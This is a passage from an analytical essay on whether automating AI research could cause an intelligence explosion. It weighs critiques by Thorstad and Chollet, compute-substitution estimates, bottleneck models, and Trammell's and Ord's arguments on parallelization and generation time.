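Thorstad also argues that Bostrom misreads history. Bostrom imagined a system whose capacity doubled every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, a pattern he thought roughly matched Moore's law and past software advances. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last, so the effort needed for each extra unit would halve every time capacity doubled. If the system then took over its own improvement, its growth would be hyperbolic. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since chip research needed 18 times as much by the end of the period, and that intelligence didn't double along with the transistors. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

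The eighteen-fold increase doesn't show this by itself. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed to add one more unit of capacity, not one more per cent. Chip density rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so by the end engineers were adding about three million times as much density each year as at the start, with 18 times the effort. If density is the measure of capacity, recalcitrance fell by a factor of about 170,000. Bostrom assumed a larger fall, but growth in his model would still be hyperbolic with this one.

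Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that intelligence lags behind hardware. If each doubling of density adds one unit of intelligence, yearly gains in intelligence stayed the same while effort rose eighteen-fold, so recalcitrance did rise. This dispute also depends on the choice of scale, and we can't learn from the history of chips which scale reflects the ability to do AI research.

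### Chollet on environments and linear science

Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up outside human society don't develop ordinary human abilities. Chollet thought that our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit what we achieve. Otherwise, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world. He concluded that civilisation as a whole, rather than any single system, will build better AI.

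Yudkowsky replied that people differ very little compared with the range of possible minds. We can't work out whether humans can build rockets from the fact that the cleverest chimpanzees can't. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days without studying human games and became far stronger than any person. No human could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone, so human limits are not a reliable guide to what a machine can do.

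AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to inferring machines' limits from those of human beings, but a weaker one to Chollet's point about environments. The program had a perfect environment to learn in, because the rules of Go are fixed and a computer can play millions of games quickly. An AI researcher has to run real experiments, and the larger ones take months.

#### Does science progress linearly?

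Chollet also argued that science progresses at a steady, linear pace even though the resources devoted to it grow exponentially. He had made this case earlier in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), where he wrote that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before, despite the enormous increase in the number of scientists.

To explain this, he simulated a new field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random amount of effort required. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with the same amount of effort available, and made the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that their effort allowed. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. In a related model of a self-improving AI, progress eventually fell towards zero.

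Chollet took the simulation to show that science gets exponentially harder, but these three figures don't fall exponentially. The first drop is 61 per cent and the next only 21 per cent. More importantly, the simulated pool of discoveries is finite, so progress has to run out. Chollet recognised that an unlimited pool would give a different result, and that progress might be exponential for a time if enough large discoveries were left. The simulation shows how an explosion could end but not that it would end early, and Chollet admitted that he had no data to test the model.

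Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent science has been linear, though he blamed bureaucracy for it. He denied that linear progress makes researchers' brains unimportant. He guessed that if researchers thought a thousand times as fast, experiments might limit progress to 50 times its current speed, which would still be a huge change. His figure is no better supported than Chollet's model. Calling progress "linear" also has the same weakness here as in chess, because nobody has a unit for how well we understand physics.

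### Which claims do the criticisms reach?

| | Growth to infinity | A rise by orders of magnitude | A few years of much faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Strong objection | Strong objection | Weaker, since many technologies have had fast periods |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Strong in the long run | Depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty | Weak if only a few doublings are needed |
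| Bottlenecks | Strong | Strong if an essential step stays slow | Limit the speed-up but may still allow a large one |
| Physical limits | Decisive | Unknown without an estimate of the limit | Weak |
| Intelligence lagging behind its inputs | Strong | Strong, but depends on the scale | Mostly beside the point, if we measure research speed |
| Dependence on environment | Strong | Moderate | Depends on how much experiments can speed up |

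The criticisms are strongest against infinite growth, which few people defend as a literal prediction. As Thorstad says, they leave the claim of growth by orders of magnitude without much support, but they don't refute it. Most of them don't rule out a few years of much faster progress, and Thorstad's remark about a hop, skip or jump is compatible with a modest version of that.

A large intelligence explosion needs more room for software improvement than it might seem. If software becomes 2.5 times as efficient in an ordinary year, a year of progress at ten times that pace would make it about 9,500 times as efficient. If the best possible software for today's chips is only a thousand times as efficient as what we have now, research at that faster pace would reach the limit in about nine months.

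## Could scarce computing power or unautomated tasks hold progress back?

Even if AI software could still become a thousand times as efficient, researchers would have to find the improvements, usually by testing ideas on computers. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If it hires another 100 researchers without buying more chips, each researcher gets one experiment every two months instead of one a month. The new researchers may still help by choosing better ideas or designing more informative experiments, but otherwise they only make everyone wait longer to use the chips.

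Automated researchers would make the queue much longer, because there could be millions of them. They would also need chips to run on, so a laboratory with a fixed stock would have fewer left for experiments.

### How easily can thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory always uses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the work it wants to do. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, the laboratory raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent.

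Researchers in a hypothetical laboratory want to choose among ten versions of a training method. They could try all ten, or spend a week studying earlier results and rule out eight. Thinking is a good substitute for compute here, so σ is well above 1. In a second laboratory, every idea needs a large training run, because researchers can't tell from small runs whether a method works at full size. If this laboratory has enough compute for ten large runs a year, it can test ten ideas whether it has ten researchers or ten thousand, so its σ is 0.

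The table shows by what factor research effort grows when a laboratory starts with equal spending on researchers and compute, then adds only researchers.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, progress has a ceiling no matter how many researchers are added. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, though at exactly 1 each extra researcher adds much less than the last.

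### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu put this choice between thinking and experiments into the Jones equation. They replace the number of researchers with research effort, F, which depends on both research compute K and researchers L:

Growth rate of A = δ × F(K, L)^λ ÷ A^β

After full automation, L again grows with A, but K stays fixed.

By an explosion, Whitfill and Wu mean that the growth rate of A keeps rising without limit. The condition for this depends on σ:

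- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, just as in the model without compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − compute's share of research spending) must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be below 0, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier.

They find a β below 0 fairly implausible. If ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

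The data used to estimate σ show how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative prices of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. They cover 27 firm-years, each of which is one company in one year. With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58. If that estimate is right, thinking can easily replace compute, and an explosion needs only r above 1.

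They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning how many runs a laboratory has the compute to do at close to the size of its largest training runs. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that every idea needs a large run.

The estimates differ so much because the two prices they use moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that they could easily substitute it for labor. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers need experiments of that size, laboratories were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests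 that they couldn't do without it.

#### Weak data

Research compute is the least reliable figure. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They admit this could badly distort the near-frontier estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the effect of changing it can't be estimated from the data.

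The staff counts include people in operations and product roles, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. Laboratories may also have bought more compute because larger models worked better, rather than because chips were cheaper. These reasons are hard to separate with 27 observations from four companies.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways.

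| | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, which rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests. With equal spending on both inputs at the start, a σ of 0.89 would let research effort rise about 300-fold before it reached the ceiling, so progress could become very fast even though it couldn't accelerate forever.

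#### Do researchers need large experiments?

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two models. The data on raw compute are better. But if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, and it changes σ completely.

Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, yet researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones. If a laboratory can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same chips. A one-off gain of this kind wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion, but if automated researchers kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller runs, the limit that computing power sets on progress would keep rising.

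More efficient training doesn't remove the computing bottleneck by itself. If a new method makes every run twice as efficient, a laboratory can use it to train a better frontier system, and experiments near the new frontier then need as many chips as before.

### How large is compute's share?

When σ is 1, the result depends on compute's share of research spending, γ (gamma). If software quality doubles, the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, but the compute for experiments stays the same. Research effort therefore rises by a factor of 2^(1 − γ), which by itself would make progress 2^(λ(1 − γ)) times as fast. The next improvement is 2^β times as hard. Progress speeds up only if λ(1 − γ) is larger than β, and dividing by β gives the condition:

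r × (1 − γ) > 1

If r is 1.4, 1 − γ must be above 0.714, so compute's share, γ, must be below about 29 per cent. The limit is 17 per cent if r is 1.2 and 47 per cent if r is 1.9. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight when they measured OpenAI's research effort. At that share, r would have to be above 3.

Even 29 per cent may be too high. The r of 1.4 comes from comparing software progress with growth in research labour, estimated from publications, and the 29 per cent limit assumes that compute grew only as fast as that labour. If compute outpaced researchers across the field by as much as it did at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, compute accounted for more of the past progress, and the limit falls to about 20 per cent.

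Compute's share also affects how much human researchers can hasten AI before any of this happens. With λ at 0.5, doubling the researchers in a field of constant size would shorten a 20-year wait to 14.1 years if compute didn't matter. With σ at 1, a compute share of two-thirds and a fixed supply of chips, it would shorten the wait only to 17.8 years. Doubling the compute instead would shorten it to 15.9 years. A funder who wanted to hasten AI would then do better to double the chips than the staff, if the two cost the same.

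### How much past progress depended on scale

Researchers may also have received credit for progress that came from larger computers. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which discoveries were responsible.

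Researchers trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but a model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction from the older design the researchers started with.

Most of the remaining progress seems to come from innovations that help more at larger scales. The most important was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

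Developers also learned to divide their compute better between making a model larger and training it on more text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 budgets, this and the transformer together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300. The two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale that counts every doubling equally. The reconstructed progress totals a 3,360-fold improvement, and the earlier estimate is 6.5 times as large.

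When an innovation saves more compute at larger scales, measured efficiency can keep rising after researchers stop inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a transformer that uses only part of its network for each word, which makes it twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. If developers train this same design with more compute every year, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

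These results suggest that the estimates of r may be too high, but cutting them by 88 per cent would be wrong. Researchers still had to invent the transformer, and a laboratory that already had enough chips would get the full benefit of a similar discovery at once, even if it never added more chips.

But the laboratory might have trouble recognising such a discovery. A method that looks only slightly better, or even worse, in a small test could be far better in a large one. Researchers would then need large runs to find it, which makes the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model more plausible.

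Because progress is concentrated in a few discoveries, a thousand extra researchers refining existing methods might save less compute than a single team that makes an advance as large as the transformer. Adding researchers could still hasten progress if it made such an advance more likely, but the timing would be much harder to predict from past averages.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their largest figures from small models. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the 2023 compute budget was more than a million times that of the smallest runs they fitted. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap with the transformers. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and systems that reason at length before answering.

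### Tasks that AI can't do

AI systems might also take over most of AI research but leave a few tasks to people, such as deciding which results to trust. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks would then apply. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous, the whole would still run at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI could do 99 per cent of the work, the limit would rise to a hundred times.

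In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) extends this idea to a laboratory that can move money between tasks. (Charles Jones, who devised the equation for research effort, is a different economist.) In this model, the rate of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest, which is measured by a number called θ (theta). When θ is −1, the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

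In the main example, a third of research spending goes on machines and other equipment and two-thirds on people, which roughly matches American and OECD statistics. If the machines became infinitely productive at what they already do, progress would be 1.5 times as fast because nobody would have to wait for them. The laboratory could also spend the third of its budget that it saved on the remaining tasks, which would make progress 1.5 times as fast again, or 2.25 times as fast in total.

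The table shows what happens if these infinitely productive machines also take over some of the human tasks.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Limit if the laboratory can't move its money | Limit in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 225 times |
| 99% | 150 times | 22,500 times |

The limit of 225 assumes that the laboratory can spend fifteen times as much on the last tenth of the human tasks and get fifteen times as much done. One laboratory might manage that by hiring, but if every laboratory tried this, wages would rise, as Goolsbee found they did when the American government spent more on research. And if the remaining work is a series of difficult decisions, fifteen times as many people wouldn't make them fifteen times as fast. A speed-up closer to 15 seems more realistic.

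In this model, AI that can do many kinds of task is more useful than AI that is very good at a few. To make progress ten times as fast, machines that took over 60 per cent of the human tasks would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's, while machines that took over 80 per cent would only have to be ten times as productive.

The main uncertainty is how strong the bottlenecks are. Benjamin Jones relies partly on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ appeared to be below 0 in every field, and about −1 in the median one. However, the study measured how teammates' contributions combine, and the contributions of people and machines may combine differently. Jones also notes that in economics, a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding hasn't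 improved at anything like that rate.

The model allows the effect of superintelligence to differ greatly between fields. Jones expects it to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but to do much less for particle physics or drug development. AI research is like software design if careful thought can replace experiments, but more like particle physics if every idea needs a large computing run, since data centres would then limit progress as accelerators do in physics.

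### What if automation continues and hardware improves?

Progress can keep accelerating even if a bottleneck never disappears. Suppose the share of work that only people can do halves every year. Some human work always remains, but Amdahl's limit on the speedup doubles every year, from ten times to twenty, forty and so on. In that case, the pace of automation matters more than whether AI can ever do everything.

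Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model of the whole economy. Its sectors form a network in which research or automation in one can make research in another more productive. For example, better AI software could help engineers design chips, and the new chips could run more automated researchers. This technological loop operates alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

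In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is a very large assumption, though the 5 per cent sounds modest. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress, so we don't know whether automation will happen fast enough to meet the model's assumptions.

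Improving hardware could sustain an intelligence explosion that software alone couldn't. For example, if σ is 1, r is 1.4 and compute's share, γ, is two-thirds, then r × (1 − γ) is only 0.47 with a fixed stock of chips, so progress slows down. But if total compute grows by more than about 30 per cent every time software quality doubles, progress speeds up, because there is more compute both for experiments and for running AI researchers.

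If software doubled every four and a half months, compute would have to double roughly every year, which is slower than OpenAI's spending on compute grew between 2022 and 2025. If software doubled every month, compute would have to grow about 23-fold a year. Chip factories take years to build, so chip supply could fall behind just as the acceleration became dramatic.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are subjective. If they are about right, chip production is the loop most likely to keep progress accelerating, but it is also the slowest because it depends on building factories.

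## How far do coordination and waiting time limit acceleration?

Even with plenty of chips and no tasks left for people, an automated laboratory would have to divide its research among millions of AI systems, and some would have to wait for others' results. Models based on the Jones equation allow for duplicated effort, but they assume that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor and that each improvement takes effect immediately. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, disputed the first assumption in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). The Oxford researcher Toby Ord examined the second in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published a month later.

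### Why extra researchers eventually stop helping

Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a shorter account of his paper. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as much, because it can build a second, identical factory. But if two research teams do the same work, the second adds almost nothing, since nobody needs two copies of the same blueprint. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

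In the Jones equation, λ (how useful parallel work is) covers part of this problem, but a constant λ gives strange results for very large workforces. With λ at 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers make progress a million times as fast. If a field of constant size needed 20 years to reach a target, the larger workforce could reach it in about ten minutes.

Trammell's example is a robot factory whose owners want to make robots more quickly or cheaply. They could hire any number of today's engineers and still not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Somebody has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and getting a better factory will probably take several rounds of this. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because engineers could test many changes at once. Better tools can therefore raise the limit on how fast the factory improves.

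He calls the tools and methods that let more researchers work together "parallelization technology". It includes the simulator and software such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. If so, we may learn little from historical data about a limit that matters only once researchers become extremely plentiful.

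*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme could produce AGI, argues that a funder can try several approaches at once but cannot as easily speed up a series of problems in which each depends on the answer to the last. Slow feedback, such as lengthy training in the physical world, also limits how much time money can save.

#### What would limit AI researchers?

One limit is the time each experiment takes, because a training run consists largely of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments at once, but it needs something else, such as faster chips, to finish each one sooner. It also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

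Coordination is the other limit. A million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating one another's work and learn from one another's results. They would have some advantages over people in doing this, because a new copy starts with everything the original knows, and copies can share code and records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects the number of researchers who can work together to jump when machines take over from people. But he thinks that number would still be finite and would have to keep rising.

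Copies may also think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though AI teams are currently much less varied.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff was more optimistic about coordination. In an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he argued that making a machine n times as large should multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because its parts could share their knowledge in every detail, whereas human scientists communicate mostly in words. This might well be true of thinking, but better communication doesn't shorten an experiment that takes three months.

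*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests how both limits might appear in practice. A growing population of AI researchers could first do the tasks that are easiest to divide. Each additional researcher would then contribute less than the last, until progress depended almost entirely on experiments that must be done in sequence. Researchers could reduce the wait by getting more out of existing data. The paper assumes that λ stays at 0.75 when it estimates that AI could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade. That estimate would be too high if the easily divided tasks ran out along the way.

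#### Three cases for an intelligence explosion

Trammell distinguishes three cases, according to how fast parallelization technology improves once AI does the research:

1. It improves at least as quickly as research effort grows. The usual condition for an explosion then still holds.
2. It improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier advances. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
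3. It improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

A simple version of this fits into the Jones equation. Let P be the number of automated researchers who can usefully work at the same time, and suppose that P grows in proportion to A^p, where A is software quality. If the chips can run more researchers than that, P replaces L:

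Growth rate of A = δ × P^λ ÷ A^β, which is proportional to A^(pλ − β)

Progress speeds up if p × r is above 1. The table is based on the assumptions that r is 1.39, λ is 1, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the limit applies from the start.

| Extra useful researchers each time software quality doubles | Trammell's case | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
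|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 82% | 23 months |
| 80% | 2 | 91% | 47 months |
| 65% | 3 | 100% | Never |
| 41% | None of the three | 116% | Never |

In the second row, where the explosion is slower, software also has to improve much more before progress is ten times as fast. It has to become about 50 million times as efficient, compared with about 3,700 times in the first row. If the best possible software is a thousand times as efficient as today's, then when software reaches that limit, progress will be about seven times as fast in the first row and 2.5 times as fast in the second.

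So an r above 1 isn't enough for an explosion in Trammell's model, although an r below 1 still rules one out if the stock of chips is fixed. He complains that hardly anyone has tried to measure the limit that coordination imposes, but he doesn't claim that it will prevent or even delay an explosion.

#### An experiment with AI agents

Trammell proposes giving the same well-defined research problem to larger and larger populations of AI agents for a fixed period. His example is training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Experimenters could measure how many agents can work on the problem before additional ones mostly repeat others' work or get in the way. They could then improve the software that coordinates the agents and measure how much that number rises.

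Each agent in a larger group can achieve less both because some progress is lost by working in parallel and because the group uses up the easy ideas sooner. Comparing ten agents working for ten weeks with a hundred agents working for one week could separate these effects, since both groups do a hundred agent-weeks of work. If they reach the same efficiency, the problem divides almost perfectly. If the larger group does worse, the difference shows how much progress was lost by doing the work in parallel.

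Trammell's paper also suggests looking at the history of improvements to NanoGPT. Improvements that work independently of each other could have been found at the same time, while those that depend on earlier ones probably couldn't.

Either study would be much cheaper than experiments on frontier models. But NanoGPT takes very little time to train, while a frontier model takes months. Such quick feedback could make large groups of agents look more useful than they would be in frontier research.

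### Why a fixed waiting time rules out infinity

Ord's argument is about time, and it would apply even if coordination were perfect. In a continuous equation, A rises at every moment, and each rise immediately speeds up the next. Suppose that the rate of change of A is A², that A starts at 1, and that we measure time in years. The solution is:

A = 1 ÷ (1 − t)

A is 2 after six months and 10 after about eleven months, and it goes to infinity at the end of the first year.

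Suppose that researchers have to finish each improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If A starts at 1 and each generation takes a year and adds A² to A, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The gains keep growing, but each is finite, and only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, so A never reaches infinity.

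Shorter generations still don't produce a mathematical singularity, as long as they have a minimum length. If each generation takes a tenth of a year and adds a tenth of A², A is only about 6 after one year, when the continuous equation has reached infinity. Half a year later it is over 16,000, so the lack of a singularity would probably not reassure people living through this growth.

#### Ord's theorem

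Ord proves that a loop with separate generations produces a mathematical singularity only if it meets two conditions:

- Infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time.
- The gains, added together, must grow without bound.

Meeting both conditions is also enough to produce one.

To meet the first condition, the generations have to shorten quickly enough. If they last 1 year, then ½, ¼ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total has no limit, although it grows so slowly that a thousand generations take about seven and a half years.

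The second condition is easier to meet. Adding the same amount to A in every generation is enough, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on. Gains that halve each time, as in Chalmers's example, don't meet it, because intelligence then never passes a fixed level.

Very large gains can't make up for generations that shorten too slowly. Ord gives two examples, which are easier to compare if A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year.

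In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. After four generations, or 25 months, A has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the generations don't shorten quickly enough.

In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. This does produce a singularity after about 100 years, even though A has only reached about 70 after 50 years.

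Most people would worry far more about the first example, so whether a model has a mathematical singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous the growth it describes would be.

### Solomonoff's explosion, with and without a minimum

In Yudkowsky's 1996 sketch, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months and so on, so it goes to infinity after four years. The sketch meets both of Ord's conditions. Ord uses the same series of doublings as a simplified version of a model that Solomonoff published in 1985.

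Suppose no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new machines. The fourth doubling, which ends at year 3.75, already takes three months, so every later one takes three months too.

| | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
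| Year 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| Year 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| Year 5 | – | 512 |
| Year 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two versions are identical until year 3.75, so until then nobody could tell from the speeds alone which one they were in. After that, the version with a minimum grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

#### What Solomonoff assumed

Solomonoff's own model is more interesting than the simplified series, because it includes money. He started from a time when AI could do the work of human computer scientists and assumed that:

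- People spend the same amount on AI computers every year.
- Each purchase immediately adds artificial researchers to the human ones, and they keep working from then on.
- The original community of researchers would halve the cost of computing every four years. Twice as many researchers would halve it in two.

The number of researchers grows faster and faster even though spending is constant, because each dollar buys more computing power than the last. If a year's spending at first buys the equivalent of 1 per cent of the human community's capacity, the model reaches infinity after 21.51 years. At 10 per cent it takes 11.11 years, and at 100 per cent 4.62 years. The first tenfold increase in spending brings the singularity forward by about ten years, and the next by about six and a half.

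Solomonoff expected 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain to cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then buy machines equal to 10 per cent of the community's capacity each year, and his model would reach infinity in about 11 years. His price of $10,000 per brain is close to the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu used in 2023. His figure of $10 million a year was less accurate, as companies now spend far more.

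Solomonoff's assumptions remove nearly every obstacle to acceleration. A thousand times as many researchers get work done a thousand times as fast, ideas don't get harder to find, and new computers arrive as soon as somebody pays for them. He knew the infinity wasn't realistic, and wrote that such a result usually shows the equations have broken down. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

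### How long does a new generation take?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions.

#### Training runs

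Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a leading AI system takes about three months to train, which is a problem for the fastest forecasts. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months, and the last three doublings of software efficiency take about two months altogether, less time than a single training run. Chan and colleagues count the benefits of each improvement immediately, but some would be available only after a new model had been trained.

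Developers could respond by shortening the training runs. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought's central estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, developers would need two, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

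This estimate assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter as AI gradually takes over research. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which the first system to automate AI research has just come out of a long training run and software is doubling every two to six weeks. Half the computing power then goes to retraining and half to improving algorithms. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

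| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Chan and colleagues' values imply about 2.6 doublings, which falls between the last two rows. Forethought concludes that if the first training run takes three months, an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

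The model still reaches infinity because it treats retraining as continuous, so it has no minimum time for a new generation. Ord's theorem implies that any such minimum, however short, would remove the infinity. The size of the slowdown before that point would depend on how soon progress reached the minimum.

#### Would developers want shorter runs?

Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so at some point waiting to start is better than training for longer.

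The faster training methods improve, the more a developer gains by starting a run later. Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips and must finish by a certain date. If training efficiency doubles every D months and the developer can't change methods during the run, the best length for the run is D ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 × D. With a doubling time of nine months, the best run lasts 13 months. If efficiency doubled every month, it would last about six weeks. So developers would have good reason to shorten their runs during an intelligence explosion, even though each run would use less computing power.

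Developers couldn't shorten training runs forever. Training is a series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. If a run needs a million updates and each takes at least half a second, the run can't finish in less than about six days, however many chips the developer has. These numbers are invented, but every run has some minimum duration. Developers would also want time to test a new system before letting it design the next one.

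#### Improvements that need no new run

Developers can improve a finished system with better instructions or tools, and perhaps with fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. They can also make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. None of this has to wait for a new model, so the loop could take days or even hours. Forethought thinks these improvements could allow a very fast takeoff if there were enough of them.

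Ord thinks a fixed model that kept redesigning its own scaffold might make some progress but would soon run out of useful changes, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. This is plausible, but he has no measurement of how far such improvements could go.

Making models cheaper to run can give a laboratory more automated researchers within days, but they are copies of the same researcher, and Trammell's limit on coordination applies to this kind of growth. To get much better researchers, the laboratory would probably have to train a new model and wait for the run to finish. A laboratory that gets around one of these limits might still run into the other.

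### Very fast progress without a singularity

Ord expects an explosion of this kind to go through several phases. AI first improves exponentially, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI systems take over the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Growth finally levels off as the room for improvement runs out. The second and third phases could both be fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion on Chan and colleagues' definition.

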